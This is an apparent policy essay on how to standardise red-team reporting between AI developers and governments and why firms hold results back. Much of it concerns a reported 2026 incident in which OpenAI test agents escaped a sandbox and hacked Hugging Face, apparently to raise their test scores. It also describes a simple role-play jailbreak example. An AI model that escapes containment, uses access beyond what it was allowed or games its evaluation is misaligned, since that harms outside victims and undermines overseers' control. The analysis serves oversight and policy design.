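# How to standardise the sharing of AI red-team results between companies and governments, and how to get firms to take part

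## What red-team reports are and why governments want them

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs attack an AI system to find how it can fail or be misused. The term comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" faced enemy "red teams". It reached AI through cybersecurity, where a red team of skilled hackers tries to break into a particular network, and became less precise along the way. Testers of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code, first have to decide what counts as breaking the system, while a hacker knows when she has got into a network. At a December 2024 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, participants from government, universities and companies acknowledged that AI red teaming had no best practices yet (CSET, 2025).

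Companies that build the largest models attack them in this way before and after release, and most of what they learn stays inside the firm. A red-team report describes what the testers attacked, how they did it, what they found and what the developer then did. Governments want these reports because officials have to judge whether a new model could help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, and the developer usually has the best evidence.

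### From attack to fix

Suppose a company sells a homework helper for schoolchildren that runs on a language model and should give hints but never the answer. A tester asks for the answer to a fractions problem, and the model declines. She then asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the answer sheet aloud. The model writes the play and includes the answer.

A flaw is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that lets someone violate a safety, security or use policy, whether or not harm has followed. It becomes a finding, meaning one weakness or dangerous capability together with the evidence for it, once the tester has saved the exact wording of the attack and the model version, and repeated the attack often enough to rule out a fluke. If the attack works in 30 of 100 attempts, the attack success rate is 30 per cent, but that figure is meaningful only if the tester also states what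 counted as success (the right answer, or any answer at all).

Someone at the company then decides how much the flaw matters, which in this case is not very much. The developers repair the model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving or doing something harmful. They might train it further to refuse such requests, or add a filter that checks each reply for a finished answer. The tester then tries the play again, followed by a poem and a letter from a grandmother, to check that the fix doesn't block only plays. If the rate drops to 2 in 100, the company should report the rates from before and after the fix. CSET also suggests running the same attacks on a version of the model without safeguards, to show how much difference the safeguards make.

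Red teaming can prove that a model has weaknesses, but officials cannot treat even a careful report as proof that testers found them all. CSET describes the results as a snapshot under specific conditions and warns that people often take them for a guarantee. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of existing practice, found that exercises differed in their purpose (often vague), in what they tested and in how the results were used. It concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater".

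### Model security and wider safety testing

If the tester had asked for instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, the same trick with the play would have been a matter of national security. It would also have raised questions of both model security and safety testing, which people who work on AI tend to treat separately. Model security is about weaknesses in the model and the systems around it: whether someone could steal its weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), tamper with it, or get past its safeguards. Safety testing is much broader and covers false or discriminatory answers, help with weapons, and a model's pursuit of goals its operators didn't intend, among other problems.

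Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden signed that October, asked developers to report their red-team results separately from their measures for protecting training runs and model weights. Its definition of red teaming, however, listed "harmful or discriminatory outputs" alongside the risks of misuse.

Getting past a safeguard is a security failure, but its severity depends on what the model can do without the safeguard, which only safety testing can establish. The order covered a model that could substantially help an amateur build a biological weapon even if its developer had fitted safeguards, since safeguards can fail.

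The questions can also arise together in a single event. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model can be dangerous while obeying its user and can disobey without being dangerous. It then cites a case in which the two risks made each other worse. In July 2026, according to an August report by the independent tester METR, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident would not have fit well on a reporting form with separate boxes for security and safety.

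### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) identifies four differences between sharing safety knowledge, formally reporting an accident and cleaning up afterwards, which policy discussions often treat as one activity. The paper comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers that have agreed to share findings with one another.

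| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Several ways at once | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Letting authorities know what has gone wrong and oversee it | Containing the damage and repairing it |
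| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies, which receive companies' reports | The company's own teams and the people affected |

The homework case would not count as an incident, because nobody outside the company has used the trick. Red-team reporting can begin at this stage, before any harm, so the Forum treats early red-team results as material for information sharing and gives the example of a developer that chooses to brief an agency on preliminary findings. Suppose a pupil discovers the trick and posts it to the class, but a teacher deletes the post before anyone reads it. That is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The Forum would generally leave near misses to voluntary channels too, because broad mandatory triggers could bury the serious reports and discourage firms from volunteering early warnings. The worry is reasonable,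 but the Forum's members are the companies that a mandatory rule would bind, so its preference for narrow duties should carry somewhat less weight.

The table does not cover laws that make a firm hand over red-team results when no incident has occurred. Like incident reports, these reports are compulsory and go one way, but they are made before any harm occurs and are meant to prevent it. Executive Order 14110 created such a requirement, and anyone who designs a standard has to decide how far to copy it. A badly drafted reporting duty can damage voluntary exchange. The Forum warns that if joining a sharing scheme exposes members to reporting requirements, companies "will rationally limit what they share". One remedy is a safe harbour, a promise or rule that protects people from legal action if they meet stated conditions.

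A red-team exercise can also become an incident. The Hugging Face break-in started as an evaluation and ended with an outside victim, so OpenAI had to contain an incident as well as write up a test result.

### What each side has and lacks

Companies can test versions of their models that the public never sees, keep a full record of every attack and change the model when it fails. Outsiders have much less access. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, has no regulatory power, and its researchers receive no information about how companies train the top models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its American counterpart is CAISI (called CAISSI in official documents since autumn 2026), the testing centre within NIST, the US national standards institute.

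Companies usually lack knowledge of the attacker. CSET gives the example of a hacker who uses a language model. How much the model helps him depends on his skill, how he uses it and the network he wants to break into, and tests of the model alone don't cover the network. CREST, a British research centre, argues in *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks* that intelligence about how malicious actors operate should supplement capability tests. It reports that 85.6 per cent of evaluations look at a model's capabilities, 5.3 per cent at how people interact with it and 9.1 per cent at its wider effects.

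Developers cannot get some of the missing knowledge themselves. Mercer and Watson (2024) observed in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* that only states, platform owners and security vendors have access to the most sophisticated malware. Later models have made much of what they wrote about AI's coding ability out of date, but their point about access does not depend on it. A laboratory that has never seen the best attack code will struggle to tell whether its model's attempt is mediocre or alarming. Governments can help. The AI Security Institute lists the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the wider national security community among its partners, and says these ties give it insight into existing threats.

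Governments can also compare results across firms. Each developer sees mainly its own results, whereas an authority with reports from five companies could notice that one attack works on four of their models. *No Safety Without Standards* (Lee, 2024) proposed that a central body make these comparisons and use them to build a risk scale, measuring how much each model helps a person beyond what the internet alone would offer. Lee wrote it as a Stanford undergraduate, and it is more an outline than a worked design, but its central body is close to what people now call a clearinghouse, an organisation that receives reports, checks and sorts them, and passes them to those who can act. The British government gave part of this job to its AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, at the start. One of the institute's three functions was to set up channels for exchanging information with private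 companies, among others.

A central store of red-team reports would attract thieves, because a detailed account of a successful attack is an information hazard (true information that helps someone do harm if it spreads). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* raises the same concern about sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in US federal systems.

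### From promises to a duty, and back

The United States began with promises that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made to the White House in July 2023. They said they would test their models internally and externally before release and share information about risks with governments and one another. Firms have since kept these commitments unevenly.

Executive Order 14110 added a legal duty three months later. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large, broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied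 to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) advised the law firm's clients that most AI systems might fall outside the requirement, though agencies could widen it.

Developers within its scope had to provide, on a continuing basis, the results of red-team tests that followed NIST guidance, along with a description of what they had done to meet safety objectives. NIST had 270 days to produce the guidance. In the meantime companies had to hand over the results of any red teaming they had conducted on four subjects:

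- whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could copy or spread itself

This interim duty covered only tests that a company "has conducted", so on a plain reading a firm that had never tested for biological risk had nothing to report under that heading. The duty also did not specify a format for reporting results.

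Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) records a workshop held that February, while NIST was working on its guidance. In an article published in March, Lee called for companies to submit detailed logs of their fixes along with the results. In Britain, researchers at CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's centre for security research, had already been working on related questions. In *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) called for reporting mechanisms into government and a central register of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system and its testing. Mercer and Watson wanted more open dialogue between AI and cybersecurity specialists. Neither proposal sets a standard for red-team reports or a plan for rewarding firms that file them. A 2024 policy brief from ZEW,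 a German economic research institute, combines the two ideas, calling for "proper incentive and coordination schemes" and standardised reporting of results under the EU's AI Act, though it may not have been the first to do so.

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required developers above the computing threshold to notify it every quarter and then answer its questions, including questions about red-team results. The department never issued a final version. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, which ended the federal duty to report. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, now marks the order as defunct.

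Federal interest returned in 2026, this time without compulsion. CIO Dive traces the change to the debut of Anthropic's Mythos model, which led the White House to reconsider the government's role in evaluating AI. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, the order also sets up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the period was 90 days in earlier drafts.

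This kind of access lets officials run their own tests rather than read the developer's results. The Congressional Research Service says participating companies may also face more probing questions about their red teaming. It adds that coverage may have gaps, because thirty days may be too short to identify the risks, the criteria may be too narrow, and major developers may decline to take part.

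## Finding out why firms hold back their results

Since President Trump revoked the federal duty to report, developers in the United States have mostly been free to choose whether to share a finding with the federal government. Anyone designing a sharing scheme needs to know why firms hold back results in order to get more of them to take part, and the reasons firms give may not be their real ones.

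Firms had reasons to hold back red-team results before the incidents of 2026. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) noted the incentives against sharing such findings. Their team at Anthropic still published 38,961 attacks, along with its instructions and statistical methods, hoping to help the field agree on norms and technical standards. The harmful outputs ranged from offensive language to subtler, non-violent wrongdoing, so the choice to publish was easier than it would be for a firm whose model can break into another company's servers.

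In June 2024, researchers proposed a US clearinghouse for reports of dual-use capabilities, which are dangerous model abilities that may also help defenders. They interviewed experts and listed what discouraged people from reporting. Their list and the events of 2026 suggest nine obstacles. Evidence for an obstacle can be a measurement, a documented case or only a claim, but none of the evidence for these nine measures how often a firm withheld a report for that reason.

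### Lawsuits

A red-team report shows what a company knew and when. If someone is later harmed and sues, their lawyers can demand the report in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. The most awkward finding is one the firm decided not to fix. Suppose the homework company's testers report that the play trick works 30 per cent of the time, and a manager writes underneath that the product should launch anyway. Kip Boyle, a security consultant on a conference panel covered in TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* (2026), warned that such a detail could become a smoking gun.

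State governments have already used OpenAI's disclosures against it. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in and related incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state relied partly on OpenAI's own statements, including an admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Eight other states had sued a month earlier. Their cases mainly concern ChatGPT's safety for children and other consumers. But Iowa and Nebraska also cite the Hugging Face breach, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes the Kansas attorney general on what OpenAI had "recently admitted" about its agents.

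These cases make lawsuits the best documented of the nine obstacles, though the evidence has limits. The states are using accounts of incidents, which are much more dramatic than an ordinary finding about a weak filter. OpenAI also gave the figure of 80 to an office that was investigating it, so this is weak evidence of what happens to a firm that volunteers a report. California's claims were untested in court when it filed them. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and stonewalling the investigation, so saying little did not protect the company from being sued.

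### Why lawyers want red teaming under privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer from an opponent if the client was seeking legal advice. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* explains how a company can try to bring its red teaming under this protection. When they wrote it, Executive Order 14110 was still in force and no court had ruled directly on whether privilege covers AI red teaming.

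A US court would probably start by asking, as most do, whether the main purpose of the tests was legal or commercial. If a company tests a hiring tool for bias so that its lawyers can advise on discrimination law, it has a good claim to privilege. The claim is weak if the company only wants to know how well the tool works, even if it brings in a lawyer. Boyle told the conference panel that copying attorneys on emails was not enough. Another panellist, the attorney David Patariu, said that claiming privilege after an engineering team had done the testing would look like an attempt to hide documents.

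Eichen and colleagues take their model from litigation over a data breach at Target. The company ran one investigation for business purposes and another under outside lawyers, and the court protected the second from disclosure because Target had kept the two apart. An AI developer could do the same with red teaming. Its engineers would test the model's performance, while outside lawyers would hire a different team to test for legal purposes. The lawyers would state that purpose in the engagement letter and have the testers link each finding to a possible liability.

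The court would then ask whether the company had given up the privilege by showing the material to others. Deliberately disclosing material to a regulator can have that effect, and sharing only a summary can lose the privilege for the full report as well. A detailed disclosure reveals the substance of the advice, and if the company shares only flattering material, the court may decide that fairness requires it to release the rest. The safest course, according to Eichen and colleagues, is to give regulators and the public nothing, or as little as possible and only at a high level. Any disclosure should omit specific findings, results and conclusions, and only employees who need the material to deal with the legal risks should see it.

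This is sensible advice for a client who expects to be sued, but it leaves an agency with almost nothing to use. Officials need the wording of the attack, the success rate and the result after the fix, all of which the lawyers would leave out. The rule on internal sharing could also keep a finding from engineers building a similar product elsewhere in the company.

However, privilege covers only communications, not the underlying facts, so opposing lawyers can still question an employee about what the model did, even if she learned it from a privileged report. Documented testing can also help a defendant. The conference panellists argued that a formal programme helps a firm show that it took reasonable precautions. Patariu said that regulators would ask what the firm did about each result.

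Given the two-track approach, a standard should start with results from ordinary business testing. Those results were probably never privileged, so a firm gives up little or no privilege by sharing them, although doing so creates another document that a plaintiff could quote. The standard should also cover how much of the firm's red teaming runs under counsel's direction, because a firm could move its most embarrassing tests to the legal track. The advice to use privilege is well documented, but it is unclear how many AI developers follow it.

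### Fear of enforcement, tested against 2026

A regulator that reads a red-team report may open an investigation. In 2024, the clearinghouse researchers listed enforcement among the barriers to reporting, and most of their examples concerned the law on dangerous knowledge. If a model works out classified facts about nuclear weapons, the person who prompted it might face criminal penalties under the Espionage Act or the Atomic Energy Act. To confirm that a model can design an illegal drug, a tester might have to make the drug. The researchers acknowledged that using AI in these ways could raise new legal questions.

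Events in 2026 offer a rough test of the more ordinary fear, that disclosure invites scrutiny. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry with a letter to the company. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked 16 detailed questions and wanted answers by 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he cited an assessment that METR had published after OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. The inquiry therefore drew partly on material that was available because the company had been relatively open.

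The Senate inquiry only loosely fits the fear. Unlike most red-team findings, the break-in had an outside victim and might have become public whatever OpenAI did. A Senate subcommittee also cannot fine a company. Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted important details, so a shorter account would hardly have satisfied him.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, seems to have begun its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says the investigation opened in the summer, and Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that it opened before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. If they are right, OpenAI's disclosure cannot have prompted the investigation, though it may have given the agency more to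 ask about. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and it wants documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that as of 1 October the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

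One documented inquiry followed a disclosure, and another investigation reportedly began without one. These two cases aren't enough to estimate how likely a disclosure is to lead to an inquiry. A better test would also count the disclosures that led to no inquiry.

Firms may also reasonably worry that what they tell one part of government in confidence will reach an enforcement agency. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a member of the White House's AI task force, though the group seems more interested in American industry's lead than in regulation.

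### Trade secrets, rivals and publicity

A full account of an attack can reveal how a filter works or what an unreleased model can do, which competitors would like to know. The clearinghouse researchers reported in 2024 that AI companies feared leaks from organisations with weaker security than their own. How much a leak might harm a company depends on what the report contains. For example, a report that a homework helper gives away answers when asked to put them in a play reveals almost nothing about how the company trained it.

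Competition law matters mainly when firms share with one another, because rivals who exchange plans for unreleased products may look as if they are coordinating. The researchers said that companies did not know whether sharing evaluation results would break antitrust rules. This is still only a claimed obstacle, and it evidently doesn't stop everyone, since members of the Frontier Model Forum now share findings under an agreement. Some AI companies have since sought antitrust exemptions so that they can agree to limit AI development, and Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of those that also call for safety regulation. An exemption for limiting development is a much bigger request than permission to warn a rival about an attack, and anyone designing a sharing scheme should treat the two separately.

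The most open company also risks looking like the most dangerous one. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But the lawsuit is weak evidence that openness brings punishment. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, was serious enough to attract attention by itself, and California's complaint is partly that OpenAI disclosed too little.

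A full account of a working attack is also an information hazard, though an attack that yields a way into a hospital's network is far more dangerous than one that yields a rude joke. The clearinghouse researchers pointed out that a lack of reporting channels can also create a hazard, because someone who finds a dangerous capability and has no trusted place to report it may publish too early and alert the people most likely to misuse it. The hazard is therefore a good reason not to publish a finding, but a much weaker reason not to share it with a secure agency. It is still unproven that this hazard explains what firms actually withhold.

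### Testers, staff time and somewhere to send the report

Outside testers may know about a flaw but be unable to disclose it. According to the clearinghouse researchers, in 2024 many employees and contracted evaluators of AI companies had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no whistleblower protection. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently made the same complaint in public. California has since passed protections for some employees of large developers, but contractors may still have no protection beyond their contracts. The state now accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, and has yet to prove it. It is still unproven that secrecy agreements reduce reports to government.

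METR's work on the Hugging Face incident shows that a developer can agree to better terms. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings. METR took no payment. But the assessment mainly covered 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation. Hawley objected that the assessors could not query the internal model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity. Capelouto and Gold report that the FTC's investigation also covers METR. Whatever the agency's reason, this may make other testers wary of publishing.

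Writing a report also takes time. Somebody has to reconstruct what the testers did, remove sensitive details and get the lawyers to approve the result. Patariu warned against relying on "scattered Jira tickets" (entries in a program for tracking tasks) as evidence of testing, and a firm with such records would have a lot to reconstruct. Testing separately for legal and business purposes costs more because it requires two teams and preferably two vendors. As a very rough guide to scale, METR's assessment involved three researchers over six days, or up to 18 person-days on site, not counting OpenAI's staff. A routine report on a weak filter should need far less, but the burden on a small developer could still be considerable. Firms could easily count the hours, but the size of the burden is unproven until they do.

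Even a willing firm needs somewhere to send its report. In 2024 the US government had no clear hub for voluntary reports on AI capabilities. Mandatory reports under Executive Order 14110 went to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which the clearinghouse researchers thought was poorly placed to share them across government on the scale required. Companies and their outside testers also had no settled way to resolve disagreements about how serious a finding was. If an agency cannot judge a report and never replies, the firm has taken a legal risk without gaining anything from it.

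The researchers called this the coordination gap, one of four they identified, and it still exists in a different form. The mandatory route has gone, and the voluntary framework of 2026 gives officials early access to models but gives firms nowhere to file findings. According to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, Senator Chris Van Hollen was still asking OpenAI in September 2026 to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. OpenAI answered his and Hawley's inquiries by pointing to the detailed report it had published. The gap is well documented, but the idea that firms would report more to a better agency is only a claim.

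There was an evaluation gap because tests were weak and often could not be reused on another company's model, and because there was a lack of public standards on which tests to run. At the end of that year, CSET's workshop still found no best practices. The reporting gap consisted of firms' disincentives to report results, and the lawsuits of 2026 have given them new reasons for caution.

The researchers also described a defence gap, in which no agency was clearly responsible for newer risks such as deception by models or their ability to act without supervision. Two years later, those demanding answers about OpenAI's runaway agents included a disaster-management subcommittee, a consumer protection agency and a state attorney general. They have good reasons to ask, but none is the kind of technical body the researchers wanted to receive and act on such reports.

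### When secrecy only protects reputation

California's lawyers have a less charitable explanation for OpenAI's silence: a company talks about trade secrets and dangerous information when it mainly wants to avoid looking careless. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes their complaint that the company answered subpoenas with a little public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state says OpenAI has still not revealed every incident it knows about. The figure of more than 80 is also higher than the number OpenAI had made public.

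OpenAI says that it investigated the Hugging Face incident extensively, published what it learned and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. California is suing the company and so has a strong incentive to make OpenAI's silence look sinister. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the 80 cases were the company's own reports, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and without a description of each, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI hid something alarming or only left out minor faults.

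It is still plausible that firms withhold results to protect their reputations, and whoever designs the sharing scheme can test this. A firm worried about trade secrets or information hazards has reason to limit who reads a report, but it should be willing to brief a secure and competent agency. Fear of lawsuits could still justify a refusal, because the briefing might waive legal privilege. If the firm keeps refusing after being offered both a secure channel and legal protection, reputation becomes the more likely explanation. The designer can also check whether the firm redacts details of successful attacks that it publishes for attacks its model resisted. The firm may have a legitimate security reason for doing this, but it should have to explain each redaction.

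### What a common format can change

A common format would help most with staff costs. A firm could record each finding once, in a form that several recipients had agreed to accept, instead of writing a new document for each agency.

A reporting standard could also make publicity fairer. Suppose one developer reports 80 losses of control in a million test runs and another reports 20 in 10,000. The first has four times as many incidents but a rate of 0.008 per cent, against 0.2 per cent for the second. The press would probably focus on the developer with 80. A standard that defined loss of control and required developers to report the number of runs would let readers compare the rates, though they would still need to know how hard the tests were. This would work only if most developers took part, because a developer that reported alone would be the only one with a number to criticise.

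A format could address concerns about trade secrets and information hazards by putting sensitive details on a separate sheet and requiring a reason beside each redaction. It could reduce the competition problem by leaving out prices, customers and launch dates. These remedies are partial because a format cannot secure an agency's servers or grant an antitrust exemption.

A standard format cannot keep reports out of court, limit an enforcement agency's powers, release a tester from a non-disclosure agreement or supply a competent recipient where none exists. It could make lawsuits easier to bring, because comparable reports would show that one company had fixed a flaw that another had not. Removing these obstacles requires changes in law, contracts and institutions, and a designer should find out how much they matter to a particular firm before spending a year on the format.

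| Obstacle | What to ask the firm | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Which findings would you share if no court could use them against you? How much red teaming do your lawyers direct? | Written legal advice against a specific disclosure; a case in which a plaintiff used a red-team report |
| Enforcement | Which agency do you fear, and what could it do with this report? | An inquiry that began after a voluntary report and relied on it, compared with reports that led to none |
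| Trade secrets | Which lines would help a competitor, and would you share the rest? | A short list of marked passages; a past leak from the proposed recipient |
| Competition law | Does the worry apply to government, to rivals or to both? | Legal advice that names the risky information; a warning from a competition authority |
| Bad publicity | Would you publish if your main rivals published the same figures? | Lost customers or hostile coverage after a disclosure, compared with a quieter firm that had similar findings |
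| Information hazards | Would you show the full attack to a secure agency? | An independent expert's view that the withheld details would help an attacker |
| Non-disclosure terms | What may your outside testers tell a government, and who has to approve it? | The contract itself; a tester whose report the firm blocked or delayed |
| Staff cost | How many hours did your last report take, and who spent them? | Time records, including legal review, for reports of different sizes |
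| No competent recipient | Where did you send your last finding, and what came back? | Unanswered reports; an agency without staff who can reproduce the result |

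## Deciding what must be reported and when

The designer of a reporting standard has to decide which risks are in scope, how severe a finding must be to require a report, whether unreleased models count, and whether reports are due after each finding, before release or at fixed intervals. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is a useful test of each choice. Three state laws on AI incidents may not have required OpenAI to report it.

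### The Hugging Face breach

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The researchers turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have had no internet access. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for material that would raise their test scores. Nobody seems to have told them to.

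KQED reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

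Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes the post, in which OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, and described its findings as preliminary. OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August, tracing the attack mainly to an internal research model with reduced safeguards.

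Other incidents came out more slowly. California alleges that by 16 November OpenAI had made public only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. A group of 15 states pressed the company for answers, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A good reporting rule would have given officials at least an outline of these incidents without a lawsuit.

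### Which risks are in scope

A narrow scope covers only dangers to national security and public safety. The Frontier Model Forum took this approach in the agreement its members signed in March 2025. They share three kinds of information: exploitable weaknesses, threats to the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Forum credits the narrow scope with bringing together the teams that build the fixes. It also reports concrete security improvements at member firms in the first year, though it is assessing its own scheme and gives no figures.

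The government's voluntary framework for testing models before release is narrower still, because it deals with cybersecurity. A model that could help an amateur grow a pathogen would fall outside the framework unless it was also strong at hacking. NIST considered a middle course in slides from May 2026, suggesting that incident guidance might cover only harms to national security and public safety. The examples of malfunction in the same slides included ordinary ones, such as false answers and flattery that encourages a user's delusions.

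The case for a wide scope is that most people harmed by AI will not be victims of a bioweapon. The OECD's common reporting framework covers harms ranging from human rights violations to injuries by robots. But *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains why one form does not suit every incident. A security team needs to know how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness and how many attackers already know about it, to judge whether publishing a warning would do more good than harm. These questions don't apply to a traffic camera that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate and got an unrelated person fined. The article proposes either leaving security incidents out of the common framework or adding extra fields for them.

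Red-team reports to national security agencies should probably cover four subjects at first: weapons that could kill many people, cyberattacks, agents that act outside their instructions, and theft of or tampering with model weights. The agencies are more likely to have staff who understand these subjects than staff who can judge a discriminatory hiring tool, so findings about such tools need a different recipient. A short list can miss surprises, so the reports could also include any finding that the developer's own testers considered serious and unexpected enough to take to senior management.

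### How severe a finding must be

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define in the same way. SB 315 also requires outside audits. Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, applied the shared definition to the breach within days of OpenAI's announcement.

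Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody and had no known cost on that scale, so only the fourth category, a model that deceives its own developer, could apply. Leaving aside when the three laws take effect, OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if it met every element of that category.

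The model must first have used "deceptive techniques" against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents got past their restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information, but that was deceptive only if they also tried to hide it. They may simply have used every means available, and nothing public in July showed whether they had tried to hide what they did.

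The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This element is arguably met, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to see whether the agents would attack a real company. The exemption makes sense in an incident law, since testers who try to provoke deception shouldn't have to file an incident report every time they succeed. But it also excludes much of what red teams deliberately elicit.

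Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena think is the hardest element to satisfy. Better hacking skills make an agent's mistakes more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI. An intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths. OpenAI's critics could reasonably reply that agents which attack a stranger's servers unasked have demonstrated this risk. Later outside reports on the breach may have strengthened this argument.

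OpenAI was therefore arguably not required to report, though the law did not clearly exempt it. California's lawsuit doesn't settle the question, because its grounds are public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Even a compulsory report would have contained little, because the three laws require not much more than the date and a brief summary. OpenAI probably disclosed more in its voluntary public post than it would have told officials on the statutory form.

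The definition is also circular. A firm often has to investigate before it can tell whether a model deceived anyone or whether catastrophic risk has risen, but an early report is meant to start that investigation.

### Two ways to set the threshold wrongly

Red teaming is meant to find dangers before they cause harm, so a reporting threshold that requires proof of harm excludes the findings it is meant to produce. If testers discovered that a released model could guide an amateur through growing a dangerous pathogen, the harm-based categories would not require the developer to file an incident report until somebody fell ill. Other parts of SB 53 reduce this gap. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, certain large developers must send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and must publish the results of such assessments when they release a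 new model. But these duties don't give officials prompt notice of a particular finding.

A reporting threshold can also be so low that the recipient gets more reports than it can handle. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before they release a model, with their claims for why the model is safe enough. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

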